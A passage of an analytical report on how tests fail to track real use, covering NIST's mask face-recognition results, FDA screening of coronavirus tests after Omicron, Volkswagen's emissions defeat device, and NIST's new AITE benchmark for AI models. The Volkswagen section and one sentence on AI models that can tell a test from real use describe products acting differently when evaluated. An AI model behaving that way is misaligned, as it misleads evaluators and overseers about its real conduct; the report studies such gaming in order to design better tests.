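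The most accurate entry, from the Chinese company TYAI, rejected 5.1% of genuine comparisons at an FMR of 1%, while the baseline rejected 6.0%. At an FMR of 0.1%, the figures were 5.5% and 7.2%. TYAI had added drawn masks to half of its training pictures, and the second most accurate entry was also trained on drawn masks. This training seems to have helped with real masks, though the entries also differed from the baseline in other ways.

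The organizers had removed the 4.4% of comparisons in which their own detector found no face. If genuine comparisons dropped out at that rate and counted as rejections, TYAI's error rate would be about 9.3% and the baseline's 10.2%. Nearly half of TYAI's errors would then come from face detection, which the competition did not test.

### How far small samples reach

The webcam studies made thousands of comparisons but involved few people. In the competition, each person supplied 400 of the 18,800 possible genuine comparisons, or 2.1%. TYAI's lead over the baseline at an FMR of 1% was about 170 comparisons, so one person with an awkward mask could account for all of it.

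The next table shows what chance alone does to a measured failure rate of about 5%, if each person either passes or fails:

| Test | People | Failures | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, drawn masks | 535,329 | about 27,000 | 4.9–5.1% |
| 2020 Rally | 582 | 29 | 3–7% |
| Damer's webcam study | 48 | 2 | 0.5–14% |

The webcam range is somewhat too wide, because several pictures of a person provide more information than one. Even so, a group of 48 is too small to show whether real masks cause 20% more errors than drawn ones or twice as many.

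False match rates are even harder to measure. Forty-eight people form 48 × 47 = 2,256 impostor pairings, with each person serving as both reference and probe. By the 3/N rule, that is too few to support an FMR below about 0.13%. At an FMR of 0.1%, a threshold may let through about 450 of the study's impostor comparisons with drawn masks. Any two participants account for 400 impostor comparisons, so a single pair who look alike could produce most of the allowed false matches, which would push the threshold up and raise the rejection rate for everybody. This alone could explain ArcFace's exception.

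With 582 volunteers, the Rally was large enough to answer DHS's main questions. Camera failure rates of 6% and 14% mean about 35 and 81 missed volunteers, a difference well beyond chance. But the Rally was too small to rank the leading algorithms. At their NIST error rates of 2.4% and 2.8%, DeepGlint and Paravision would have had about 14 and 16 failures, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Even a combination that identified all 582 volunteers without masks could still have a true failure rate of one in 200, which is higher than the best algorithms' error rate on NIST's border photographs.

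Testing the same people under both conditions makes the comparison more precise for a given sample size. Suppose 29 of the 582 volunteers fail with a drawn mask and 41 with a real one, and 25 of them fail with both. Only the 20 people who fail with just one type of mask affect the comparison, 16 with the real mask and four with the drawn one. The difference is 12/582, or 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about √20/582, or 0.8 points. With two separate groups of 582 people, the standard error would be 1.4 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

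DHS had collected suitable pictures for such a comparison. Separately from the checkpoint test, it photographed all 582 volunteers against a grey background with two devices, producing 5,820 pictures. Each volunteer was photographed bare-faced, in their own mask, and in three standard masks: a black surgical mask, a blue surgical mask and a round white KN95. The standard masks resemble the shapes and colors NIST had drawn. Anyone with access to the pictures could have drawn NIST's masks on the bare faces and measured, for each algorithm, how much the results differed from those with real masks. The Federal Laboratory Consortium reported in 2020 that NIST's researchers were interested in checking their results against the DHS images, but no such comparison seems to have appeared.

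## Coronavirus tests when the Omicron variant arrived

The World Health Organization named the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 26 November 2021. By then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 400 coronavirus tests and sample collection kits, which developers had checked on earlier forms of the virus. The FDA published its first finding from live Omicron virus 32 days after the variant was named, whereas NIST had needed 138 days for its first mask results and 264 for its report on newer software. The FDA warned that rapid tests might have become less sensitive, but it gave no numbers with this finding. Later field studies mostly found little difference in rapid tests' sensitivity between Omicron and Delta, the variant it replaced.

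### How a mutation can defeat a test

A genetic test, usually a polymerase chain reaction (PCR) test, looks for short stretches of the virus's genetic code. The laboratory adds primers, short strands that bind to a matching stretch, and the reaction copies that stretch until there is enough to detect. If a mutation deletes the stretch, the primers have nothing to bind to, and an infected person tests negative however much virus the sample contains.

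A rapid antigen test detects the virus's nucleocapsid protein, which packages its genetic material. Antibodies on a strip bind the protein, and a line appears once they have bound enough. Each antibody binds only a small patch of the protein, so most mutations don't affect the test. A mutation that changes the patch can weaken the binding, and the sample must then contain more protein for the line to appear. The test still works for people with a lot of virus but misses more of those with little, so its sensitivity, the share of infected people who test positive, falls.

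According to *Accuracy of 2 Rapid Antigen Tests During 3 Phases of SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, a single mutation can affect a genetic test, but it may take several to affect an antigen test. Rao, Westbrook and colleagues (2023) note in *Sensitivity of rapid antigen tests against SARS-CoV-2 Omicron and Delta variants* that Omicron's nucleocapsid protein differed from Delta's by seven altered amino acids and a short deletion.

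### Arrangements made before Omicron

The FDA had begun addressing variants before Omicron arrived. In January 2021 it warned laboratories that mutations could affect genetic tests, and in February it advised developers to compare their primers regularly with newly published virus genomes. It also indicated that a 5 percent drop in a genetic test's performance might be a problem, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *FDA issues new policy for evaluating impact of viral mutations on COVID-19 tests*.

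On 23 September 2021, nine weeks before Omicron was named, the FDA issued a letter, *Establishing additional Conditions of Authorization*, covering genetic, antigen and antibody tests already on sale. Developers now had to evaluate the effect of mutations continuously and notify the FDA immediately if one changed their product's expected performance. On request, they had to hand over their records within 48 hours and change their labels within seven days. They also had three months to add a notice that performance might vary with the variants in circulation, and that the accuracy figures reflected the variants common at the time and place of the original study.

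The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied the laboratory work through its Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics program (RADx), which had formed a task force on variants in January 2021. *RADx Variant Task Force Program* (Creager, Blackwood and colleagues, 2021) describes software that downloaded new virus sequences every day, compared them with the primers of each participating test, and scored each mismatch from 0 to 5 by its likely effect. The task force also had more than 85,000 patient specimens, some heat-treated and some not, and laboratories that could run competing products on the same material.

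No specimen bank could have held Omicron samples before the variant emerged, but RADx had Delta specimens for comparison, contracts with three clinical laboratories that could supply new samples, and established procedures for testing them.

### Screening genetic tests by computer

On 30 November, four days after Omicron was named, the FDA's acting head, Janet Woodcock, said that widely used PCR and antigen tests had a "low likelihood of being impacted". She described the review as preliminary and warned that obtaining patient samples takes time.

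Genetic tests could be screened without samples, by comparing Omicron's published genome with the stretches that each test looks for. The FDA posted its first list of affected tests on 3 December, according to its *Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) updates*. On 6 December it added the first test that it expected to miss Omicron altogether, as American Hospital Association's *FDA identifies molecular tests impacted by COVID-19 omicron variant* (2021) reported. By 27 December it had identified three such tests, listed in FDA's *SARS-CoV-2 Viral Mutations* and a later version of the same page:

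| Test | Targets lost to Omicron | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Tide Laboratories DTPM | 1 of 1 | Modified, authorized again on 22 December 2021 |
| Meridian Revogene | 1 of 1 | Not yet distributed, later modified |
| Applied DNA Sciences Linea | 2 of 2 | Withdrawn, authorization revoked on 20 April 2022 |

The first two tests could not detect Omicron because of the same deletion of nine genetic letters. Tide added a primer that could detect the variant and received a new authorization 16 days after the FDA's warning. Few patients can have received false results from these two tests, since the FDA did not believe that laboratories used Tide's test in high volume and Meridian had not begun to distribute Revogene.

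The Linea kit had a second target as a backup, a design the FDA recommends. The design had worked against the earlier Alpha variant, which disabled only one target. But both targets were in the gene for the spike protein, where Omicron had an unusually large number of mutations, and Omicron disabled both. Backups in other genes can also fail. Omicron disabled one of the three targets in DxTerity's test in 2021, and some of its descendants disabled a second, which made inconclusive results more likely.

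A test that failed to detect one target but still detected the others could help laboratories find the new variant. A positive sample with one target missing was probably not Delta, so the FDA advised laboratories to send such samples for sequencing first. NIST's face recognition benchmark had no comparable signal that the faces in front of cameras had changed.

### Inactivated virus, then live virus

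Antigen tests were much harder to screen by computer. For most of them, nobody knew exactly which part of the protein the antibodies bound to, and the protein's folded shape made the effect of a mutation hard to predict. Creager and colleagues had little confidence in their software's risk scores for these tests, so RADx had to run the products on Omicron samples.

A laboratory first tried antigen tests on samples from Omicron patients that it had heated to inactivate the virus. These tests detected Omicron about as well as they detected other variants. The FDA first added information on Omicron and antigen tests to its website on 22 December, according to its *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* of the following day. That information probably included the result from heated samples.

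RADx then used patient samples containing live virus. On 28 December, the FDA announced in another *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* (2021) that antigen tests "do detect the omicron variant but may have reduced sensitivity". The agency considered live-virus samples the best short-term way to measure true performance, and heated samples the best option when live virus was not available. It said neither could replace a clinical study.

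The FDA published no sample sizes or sensitivity figures for either round. It also did not name the products, as Leonhardt (2021) reported in *FDA says antigen COVID tests may be less effective at detecting Omicron*. With 41 antigen tests authorized, schools and employers could not tell whether the tests they used were affected.

The FDA also did not explain why the two rounds disagreed. Heat may have changed the protein. It can break virus particles open and alter the shape of proteins, which may expose or destroy the patch that an antibody binds to. If heating does this to both variants, it could hide a difference that exists in fresh samples. NIST's drawn masks had a similar weakness because they could not affect the camera. The samples in the two rounds may also have contained different amounts of virus, or RADx may have tested different products.

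### RNA or protein as the yardstick

Rao and colleagues, who worked with the NIH task force, later showed how much such a comparison depends on the samples and on what researchers measure in them. They ran two common antigen tests, BinaxNOW and QuickVue, on samples from 75 people with Delta and 84 with Omicron. For each sample they measured the virus's genetic material (RNA), which PCR detects, and its nucleocapsid protein, which antigen tests detect. PCR roughly doubles the genetic material in each cycle, so a sample that needs few cycles contains a lot of RNA. The table gives the percentage of samples that each test detected:

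| Samples | BinaxNOW, Delta | BinaxNOW, Omicron | QuickVue, Delta | QuickVue, Omicron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.3 | 45.7 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Much RNA (24 cycles or fewer) | 93.3 | 58.0 | 93.3 | 76.8 |
| Much protein (1,000 picograms per milliliter or more) | 91.2 | 85.7 | 94.1 | 97.1 |

Among samples with a lot of RNA, both tests seem to have performed worse on Omicron, though only BinaxNOW's drop was statistically significant. Among samples with a lot of protein, the difference between the variants nearly disappeared. Rao and colleagues found the same pattern when they diluted pooled samples and tested them with ten products. Seven of the ten needed up to almost ten times as much RNA to detect Omicron. When the samples were compared by protein instead, only BinaxNOW looked potentially weaker.

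Comparisons by RNA and by protein gave different results because the Omicron samples contained less protein than the Delta samples for the same amount of RNA. For a given amount of protein, the Omicron samples needed 6.8 fewer PCR cycles, which corresponds to about 110 times as much RNA (2^6.8). Storage accounts for part of this difference, because the laboratory had frozen and thawed the Delta samples twice before measuring them but measured the Omicron samples fresh. In a separate experiment, freezing and thawing samples twice added about 2.1 PCR cycles, equivalent to losing more than three quarters of the measurable RNA, but reduced the protein by only 16%. Heating might distort a comparison in the same way if it affects RNA and protein unequally.

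The timing of tests may explain much of the rest. About 78% of the Omicron patients had had symptoms for three days or less, compared with 23% of the Delta patients. RNA rises before protein does, so an early sample can contain plenty of RNA but too little protein for an antigen test to detect.

On this evidence, Omicron's mutations barely affected most antigen tests. The FDA's warning could still have been right in practice. If people with Omicron tested themselves sooner after symptoms began, a test would miss more of them even if its antibodies worked as well as before.

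Some of the early alarm also came from a mismatched comparison. Apurv Soni, who led a study of home tests, told UMass Chan Medical School (2022) that most reports of a longer delay before antigen tests turned positive relied on a study that compared nasal antigen tests with PCR tests on saliva. The antigen tests could look worse in that study simply because the two samples came from different parts of the body.

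### Delta and Omicron in the field

Soni's study, a collaboration between the NIH, the FDA and UMass Chan, had begun enrolling people on 18 October 2021, before anyone had heard of Omicron, and it was still running when the variant spread. Participants without symptoms took an antigen test at home every 48 hours for 15 days and mailed a nasal swab to a laboratory for PCR each time. They used one of three brands, BinaxNOW, QuickVue or BD Veritor. In the journal version of October 2022, 207 of the 5,779 eligible participants became infected, 58 with Delta and 149 with Omicron. The antigen tests detected the following shares of them:

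| Time of the antigen test | Delta | Omicron |
|---|---|---|
| Same day as the first positive PCR | 15.5% | 22.1% |
| Within 48 hours | 44.8% | 49.7% |
| Within 48 hours, if PCR stayed positive that long | 81.5% | 78.0% |

The figures are low because the study caught infections within about two days of when they first became detectable. None of the differences between the variants was statistically significant, and the article concluded that the tests were not inferior for Omicron.

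207 infections are too few to support so strong a conclusion. At 48 hours, the tests' sensitivity was five percentage points higher for Omicron, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 points lower to 20 points higher. To reliably detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 75%, a study would need about 1,100 infected people per variant. The estimates were also unstable. An earlier version of the study, by Soni, Herbert and colleagues (2022), put the 48-hour figure for Omicron at 60.9%, based on 92 people, and the figure fell by 11 points as the group grew to 149. The study also combined three brands of test, so a loss of sensitivity in one could have gone unnoticed.

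*Can variants, reinfection, symptoms and test types affect COVID-19 diagnostic performance* used a far larger dataset, the Czech infection registry, to match antigen and PCR results from 20,121 cases in the Delta period and 47,104 in the Omicron period. When people took both tests on the same day, the antigen tests detected 80.4% of Delta infections and 81.4% of Omicron ones. Both figures may be too high if people with a positive antigen test were more likely to get a PCR test. Although the average was stable, the tests performed worse for people who had been infected before, with the odds of detecting Omicron about 17% lower.

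Individual products varied much more than the average. In Berlin, *Performance of 20 rapid antigen detection tests to detect SARS-CoV-2 B.1.617.2 (Delta)* found that the 20 tests overall detected Delta and Omicron about equally well, but three did worse on Omicron than on older variants, and two of those three also did worse on Delta. In Britain, *Comparison of the analytical and clinical sensitivities of 34 rapid antigen tests* gives results for five products on patient samples, and all five detected a larger share of Omicron samples than of Delta samples. Hotgen's test detected 44% of 52 Delta samples and 84% of 45 Omicron samples.

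Studies of Omicron disagreed widely, even about a single product. *The Performance of Lateral Flow Tests in the Age of the Omicron*, a review from November 2022, includes a San Francisco study in which BinaxNOW detected 95% of infections that PCR found within 30 cycles. Rao and colleagues used nearly the same cutoff and got 46%. They put small amounts of stored sample onto the swabs, while the San Francisco team swabbed people directly. PCR machines also differ in how many cycles they need to detect the virus. The review nevertheless concluded, mostly from small early studies, that antigen tests did worse with Omicron overall.

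### How long each answer took

| Date | Result | Days since Omicron's naming |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2021 | FDA's preliminary review | 4 |
| 3 December 2021 | First list of affected genetic tests | 7 |
| 6 December 2021 | First genetic test expected to fail | 10 |
| 22 December 2021 | First antigen information, probably from heated samples | 26 |
| 28 December 2021 | Live-virus result and warning | 32 |
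| 28 February 2022 | First version of Soni's field study | 94 |
| 11 October 2022 | Journal version | 319 |
| 20 September 2023 | Rao's comparison of RNA and protein | 663 |

The first US Omicron case was confirmed on 1 December, so the live-virus result came only 27 days after samples from American patients could have been available. Replacing heated samples with live ones took about six days, which was a short wait for a result that changed the FDA's advice. The explanation for the apparent loss of sensitivity came much too late for anyone to use during the Omicron wave.

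The comparison with NIST makes the FDA look somewhat better than it should. By November 2021, the FDA had been dealing with coronavirus variants for almost a year and expected more, while nobody had warned NIST to prepare for masks.

### What the FDA could require

The FDA could impose the September 2021 duties because the tests were sold under emergency authorizations, which let the agency set conditions and change them later. To protect public health, it can also revoke an authorization. NIST could only invite new software from developers and publish the results.

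The FDA advised laboratories not to use the three failing genetic tests until the problem was solved. The makers modified or withdrew them, so the FDA did not have to force any off the market. The FDA also linked mutations in Omicron or its descendants to a possible loss of performance in two antigen tests, Luminostics's Clip COVID and Xtrava Health's SPERA. Both manufacturers later asked the FDA to revoke their authorizations, and it did so in May and August 2023.

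The antigen results came quickly because RADx did its own laboratory work, not because of these powers. Without that work, the FDA would have had to rely on manufacturers to obtain Omicron samples and report unfavorable results about their own products.

In its warning of 28 December, the FDA kept all the antigen tests authorized and told people to continue using them. It advised anyone who tested negative but had symptoms or a likely exposure to get a genetic test. Withdrawing the rapid tests would have disrupted the government's imminent distribution of half a billion free tests. The FDA later revised the authorizations of all antigen tests so that their labels would include instructions to repeat the test after a negative result.

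Soni, Herbert and Lin (2023) found in *Performance of Rapid Antigen Tests to Detect Symptomatic and Asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 Infection* that two tests 48 hours apart detected 93.4% of infections in people with symptoms. In people without symptoms, two tests detected 62.7% and three detected 79.0%. In the first days of an infection, a second test is more likely to detect the virus because it has multiplied since the first test. The FDA could therefore reduce missed infections by changing the instructions to call for repeat testing, without first measuring how much sensitivity each product had lost.

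## Diesel cars that recognized the emissions test

From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), a harmful group of air pollutants, in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had programmed the cars to detect the government's test and fully clean their exhaust only during it. There had been no sudden change in driving conditions comparable to the arrival of masks at the border or the Omicron variant of the coronavirus.

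### Half an hour on rollers

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new model. The manufacturer runs the required tests itself, and the EPA repeats them on a selection of cars at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. During the test, the car's wheels turn rollers that simulate road resistance. A driver follows a prescribed second-by-second speed schedule while equipment collects the exhaust for analysis.

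The main driving cycle, the Federal Test Procedure, simulates city traffic. It takes about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 kilometers at an average of 34 km/h. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) lists four other cycles for highway driving, aggressive driving, hot days with the air conditioning on, and cold weather.

Federal regulations specify the emissions test cycles in advance. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that publishing the conditions lets an independent party repeat the test fairly, but also lets manufacturers know exactly what the car will go through. NIST also published its face recognition test procedure but kept the photographs private, whereas the emissions cycles had no hidden part.

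### One mode for the test, another for the road

In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter NOx limits were about to take effect. According to the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the company, supervisors realized that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would want to buy. One kind of catalyst for removing NOx uses extra fuel, and another needs refills of a urea solution. In its larger engines, Volkswagen injected less of the solution on the road than during emissions tests, which allowed a smaller tank, a bigger trunk and longer intervals between services.

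An engine's computer receives readings such as speed, and Volkswagen's software used them to check whether the car was following one of the published test cycles. If it was, the car ran in a mode that met the NOx limit. Otherwise it ran with much weaker emission controls. US law calls this a defeat device, a design feature that makes emission controls less effective in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage. Manufacturers must tell the EPA about any feature that adjusts the controls to driving conditions, but Volkswagen did not disclose this one.

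In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in test mode on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could stand for long. They reprogrammed the cars to start in road mode and switch only when the software detected a test. They also added a check of the steering wheel, because drivers don't turn it during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement. If the engineers were right about the failures, the EPA had certified the cars in a mode that they were not built to sustain.

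### Three cars in California

European researchers had already found that diesel cars emitted on average four to seven times their NOx limits on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental research organization, wanted to know how diesels performed under the much stricter American limit. It hired a team at West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

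In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) describe driving three cars around California in the spring of 2013 with portable instruments on board that measured the exhaust continuously. They rented two and got the third from a private owner. Cars A and B had the same 2.0-liter engine but different NOx catalysts. Car C was heavier, with a 3.0-liter engine. The report did not name the models, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two high emitters, A and B, were Volkswagens.

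For each route, dividing the grams of NOx by the kilometers driven gives a figure to set against the limit of 0.043 grams per kilometer. In downtown Los Angeles, car B emitted 0.809 grams per kilometer, or 19 times the limit (0.809/0.043). The table gives the average multiple for each route, with the California Air Resources Board's laboratory results for comparison:

| Test | Car A | Car B | Car C |
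|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, Federal Test Procedure | 0.5 | 0.4 | not tested |
| Highway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| City, San Diego | 34 | 16 | not driven |
| City, San Francisco | not driven | 19 | 1.2 |

High emissions on the road do not prove cheating. Car C also emitted far more than the limit in the hills, where the route climbed about 1,000 meters. No certification cycle represents that kind of driving well, so the car may have exceeded the limit there simply because the driving was more demanding.

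The Los Angeles city route is more telling, because it follows, with small changes, the streets on which the government had based the Federal Test Procedure. Traffic was slower than in the official cycle, at 24 km/h instead of 34, but that hardly explains why both Volkswagens emitted about 50 times as much NOx there as on the rollers. (Car C had an easier drive on this route, because its turn fell on a public holiday. San Francisco gives a fairer comparison with car B.)

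Other innocent explanations don't account for the high road emissions either. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have made the cars cleaner, since catalysts work poorly when cold. The portable instruments were accurate enough, measuring 0.015 grams per kilometer for car B in the laboratory, where the fixed equipment measured 0.018. Car A emitted more NOx while burning soot out of its particle filter, but it exceeded the limit about tenfold on the highway even when it wasn't doing so.

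Thompson and colleagues suggested that car B might have too small a catalyst, or a setting that saved urea solution, and did not accuse anyone of cheating. They had checked all three cars for fault codes and took the good laboratory results as further evidence that cars A and B were working as intended.

They also warned against generalizing from three cars. Three were far too few to estimate how much NOx American diesels emitted in total, but they were enough to show that something was wrong with these two models, because the difference was so large. In the studies of real and drawn masks, researchers were looking for perhaps a twofold difference, and 48 people were too few for that.

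### Sixteen months to an admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, two months before the date on the report. A company task force prepared answers for the EPA and the California Air Resources Board, and supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In October, employees blamed the results on driving patterns and technical problems. The California agency ran more tests of its own and asked increasingly specific questions.

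The regulators then threatened not to certify the company's 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee ignored his superiors' instructions and told California officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently when tested on rollers. The company formally admitted to using the defeat device on 3 September.

On 18 September 2015, the EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars, as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced. A second notice in November covered the 3.0-liter engines. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the total at about 590,000 vehicles. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

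The first notice came 491 days after the date on the university's report, nearly twice as long as NIST took from the start of the pandemic to its second mask report. Volkswagen caused most of this delay. The road measurements had shown that the cars polluted too much but not why, and the regulators got the explanation only when they threatened to keep new models off the market. NIST could not have pressured a face recognition company that way.

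### Why more laboratory tests would not have helped

The EPA could have tested far more Volkswagens without finding the problem. Car B's three laboratory runs averaged 0.016 grams per kilometer, with a standard error of about 0.001. Three hundred runs with the same spread would have cut the standard error to about 0.0001, but the average would still have been around 0.016, about a fiftieth of what the car emitted in Los Angeles.

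Testing cars from ordinary owners had not helped either, because those tests also used rollers and the standard cycles. Since 2004, manufacturers had to retest privately owned cars at about 10,000 and 50,000 miles, and the EPA tested some as well. No federal rule required road tests of passenger cars, although one did for heavy trucks.

Choosing the cars in secret would have made no difference, because every car of an affected model carried the software. Testing on a different published cycle could also miss the software. When California's laboratory ran car B on the European cycle, the car emitted 0.037 grams per kilometer in one comparison, which was below the American limit.

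The Volkswagen case differs most from the mask case in that the cars worked one way in the laboratory and another on the road, so laboratory tests measured only the first. NIST could repair its benchmark with new images because an algorithm applied the same fixed method to any photograph, whether at NIST or at an airport. That was true even if a developer had tuned the software to a fixed image collection. More data of the same kind cannot fix a test that the product can recognize, whether the product is a car or an AI model that can tell a test from real use. The tester has to change the conditions so that the product no longer recognizes the test, or measure the product in use.

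### Unannounced conditions in the United States

A week after the first notice, the EPA told manufacturers to expect extra tests. Bunker (2015) wrote in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* that the agency might look for defeat devices using any driving cycle and conditions that a car could plausibly meet in everyday use. He did not specify the cycles or conditions, so manufacturers had no new cycle to program their cars to recognize. Associated Press reporters Daly and Krisher (2015) wrote that the agency would also test cars on the road.

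The EPA already had the power to do this. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2013) allowed such tests in almost the same words. The agency also knew of the danger, having brought defeat device cases from 1973 onward, including one against Volkswagen in 1974. It explained to the Inspector General that diesels were a very small share of American cars, that Volkswagen had concealed the software, and that the agency had relied on the standard test cycles.

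The new program, called special testing, uses variations on the standard cycles, entirely new cycles, and portable instruments on the road. Small variations help distinguish cheating from the effects of hard driving. Suppose the EPA runs the usual cycle, then repeats it with two stretches swapped. The engine does almost the same work, so its NOx emissions should barely change, and the manufacturer would need to explain a rise from 0.02 to 0.8 grams per kilometer. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes of this kind without reading the car's software, and demonstrates it on two Mercedes-Benz cars.

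The EPA Office of Inspector General found that, by 2018, special testing had caught violations by other manufacturers. This is good evidence that special testing detects violations the standard cycles miss, but it does not show how much NOx emissions fell. The auditors also recommended making better use of remote sensing, in which roadside instruments measure the exhaust of passing cars. Remote sensing gives software even less to detect than a road test does, because nobody attaches equipment to the car or plans its route.

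### Europe's test on the road

The European Union had begun work on a road test before the scandal. Thompson and colleagues reported in 2014 that the EU's working group favored two options, randomly generated laboratory cycles and road tests with portable instruments. ICCT (2014) combined data from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, covering more than 6,400 kilometers. Most of the European data came from members of the working group, which by then was preparing to add road tests to the approval of new cars.

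The EU chose the road and allowed cars to emit more there than in the laboratory:

| Test of new diesel models | NOx allowed, grams per kilometer | Multiple of laboratory limit |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.080 | 1 |
| Road, from September 2017 | 0.168 | 2.1 |
| Road, from January 2020 | 0.114 | 1.43 |

Some allowance is reasonable because road results vary with traffic, weather and the driver, and portable instruments are less precise than laboratory equipment. Car A's two highway runs in California differed by a factor of two, though one included rush-hour traffic and the burning of soot. But instrument error alone could not justify a multiple of 2.1, which mainly gave manufacturers time to adapt. In the meantime, a car could legally emit twice the laboratory limit on the road.

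Even the looser rule would have excluded cars like the two Volkswagens, whose emissions on the California routes were two to nine times the rule's limit. Roadside measurements in European cities have since shown much lower NOx emissions from diesel cars approved under the road test than from earlier models. Manufacturers were also fitting better catalysts and facing prosecution in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the test.

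## NIST's blind tests for general-purpose AI models

In July 2026, NIST opened the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a benchmark for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which people can use for many tasks that the developer did not specify. AITE uses sequestered test data, one of the main safeguards of the face recognition benchmark. The program is voluntary and began with three tests of how well models interpret images, as NIST (2026) announced on 27 July.

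Organizations can take part as data providers or model providers. A data provider gives NIST a task and an original dataset that others cannot access, and learns how leading models perform on that data. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard that lists each model's name and score with a measure of uncertainty. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows.

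NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases. In the first, it will accept "a very limited number" of additional tests and models, mainly to practice working with outside organizations. It will accept a small number in the second phase and a large number in the third. In the fourth, it will keep adding tests as new needs emerge. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests that run automatically, but it has set no dates because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organizations take part.

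### Three tests and one model

At launch, NIST had results for a single open-source model from the fall of 2025, listed only as "Example Model 1". The scores in the table come from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, and the trial counts come from its *AITE Overview*. Lower scores are better. The last column, derived from NIST's scoring formulas, shows the score of a program that ignores the images and always gives the same answer.

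| Test | Trials | Example model (95% interval) | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots: does a diagram show no dot, one or two? | 641 | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) | at most 0.22 |
| Genome: are all the listed variants correct? | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) | 0.50 |
| Public safety: do three video frames show an emergency? | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) | 1.00 |

On two of the three tests, the model did worse than a program that ignores the images. For quantum dots, which are tiny structures that trap single electrons, the model has to give a probability for each of three possible states. Answering one third for each state gives an error of at most ((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²)/3 = 0.22. The model's error was 0.27, but it may still have learned something from the diagrams. A model that always chose one state with complete certainty would also have an error of about 0.27 if it were right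 60% of the time, because the formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The genome result is stranger because the model did worse than chance. The score is the average of two error rates, so tossing a coin would give about 0.5. The model scored 0.561 on 10,000 images, which is too far above 0.5 to be bad luck. Reversing all its answers would have given 0.439. Perhaps the model consistently misread some feature of the images, or the wording of the prompt caused the errors. NIST doesn't explain the score on its results page.

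The public safety score looks excellent, but its interval probably understates the uncertainty. In the test specification, NIST (2026) counts a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed emergency and assumes that emergencies make up 1% of cases. The score is then

miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

where 1,980 is 20 × 0.99/0.01. A single false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66. If NIST applied these weights as printed, the model must have raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the emergencies. By the 3/N rule of thumb, zero false alarms in 3,000 trials are still compatible with a true rate of 0.1%. That rate would add about 2 to the score and make the model worse than one that never raises an alarm. NIST calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the observed results over and over. Results without a false alarm can never produce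 a sample with one, so the interval leaves this risk out.

In mid-August 2026, the results page still listed only the example model, so nobody could yet use AITE to choose between products. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* also warns that results "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks". NIST hopes some generalization will become possible "in some circumstances" once it has many tests. This caution seems right to me, and it may still be needed after hundreds of tests. A border agency could look for face recognition results on photographs like its own, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses that NIST could sample fairly. AITE will instead cover the tasks for which somebody offers data.

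### How AITE differs from the face recognition benchmark

| Feature | FRVT | AITE |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the test data | Largely US government photographs, held by NIST | Datasets from data providers, held by NIST |
| Who runs the software | NIST, on its own machines | NIST, if the model fits its interface |
| How often a developer may submit | Once every four months | No limit in the road map |
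| Frozen versions | Yes, numbered libraries with fixed parameters | No rule in the road map |
| How a new condition becomes a test | NIST finds or makes new images | A provider offers data and NIST decides whether to use it |

Participants must also accept an evaluation plan and a participation agreement, which may add further limits. Some limit on submissions would be useful, because AITE's tests are much smaller than the face recognition ones. The interval for the quantum-dot score implies a standard error of about 0.015, so a developer who submitted 30 equally good versions could gain up to about 0.03 by luck, though probably less, since similar models tend to fail on the same images. On a million border photographs, the gain from doing this was about 0.0001. Developers do submit many versions where they can. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a paper on secret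 AI tests, cites a case in which a leading AI company tried 27 private versions on a public leaderboard and then published the best one.

Freezing versions matters most after a sudden change, because NIST can then run stored software under the new conditions, as it did for its first mask test. NIST can do the same with an open-source model, since anyone can keep its files. But if a company changes a model without renaming it, an AITE score listed under that name may be for a version that customers can no longer buy.

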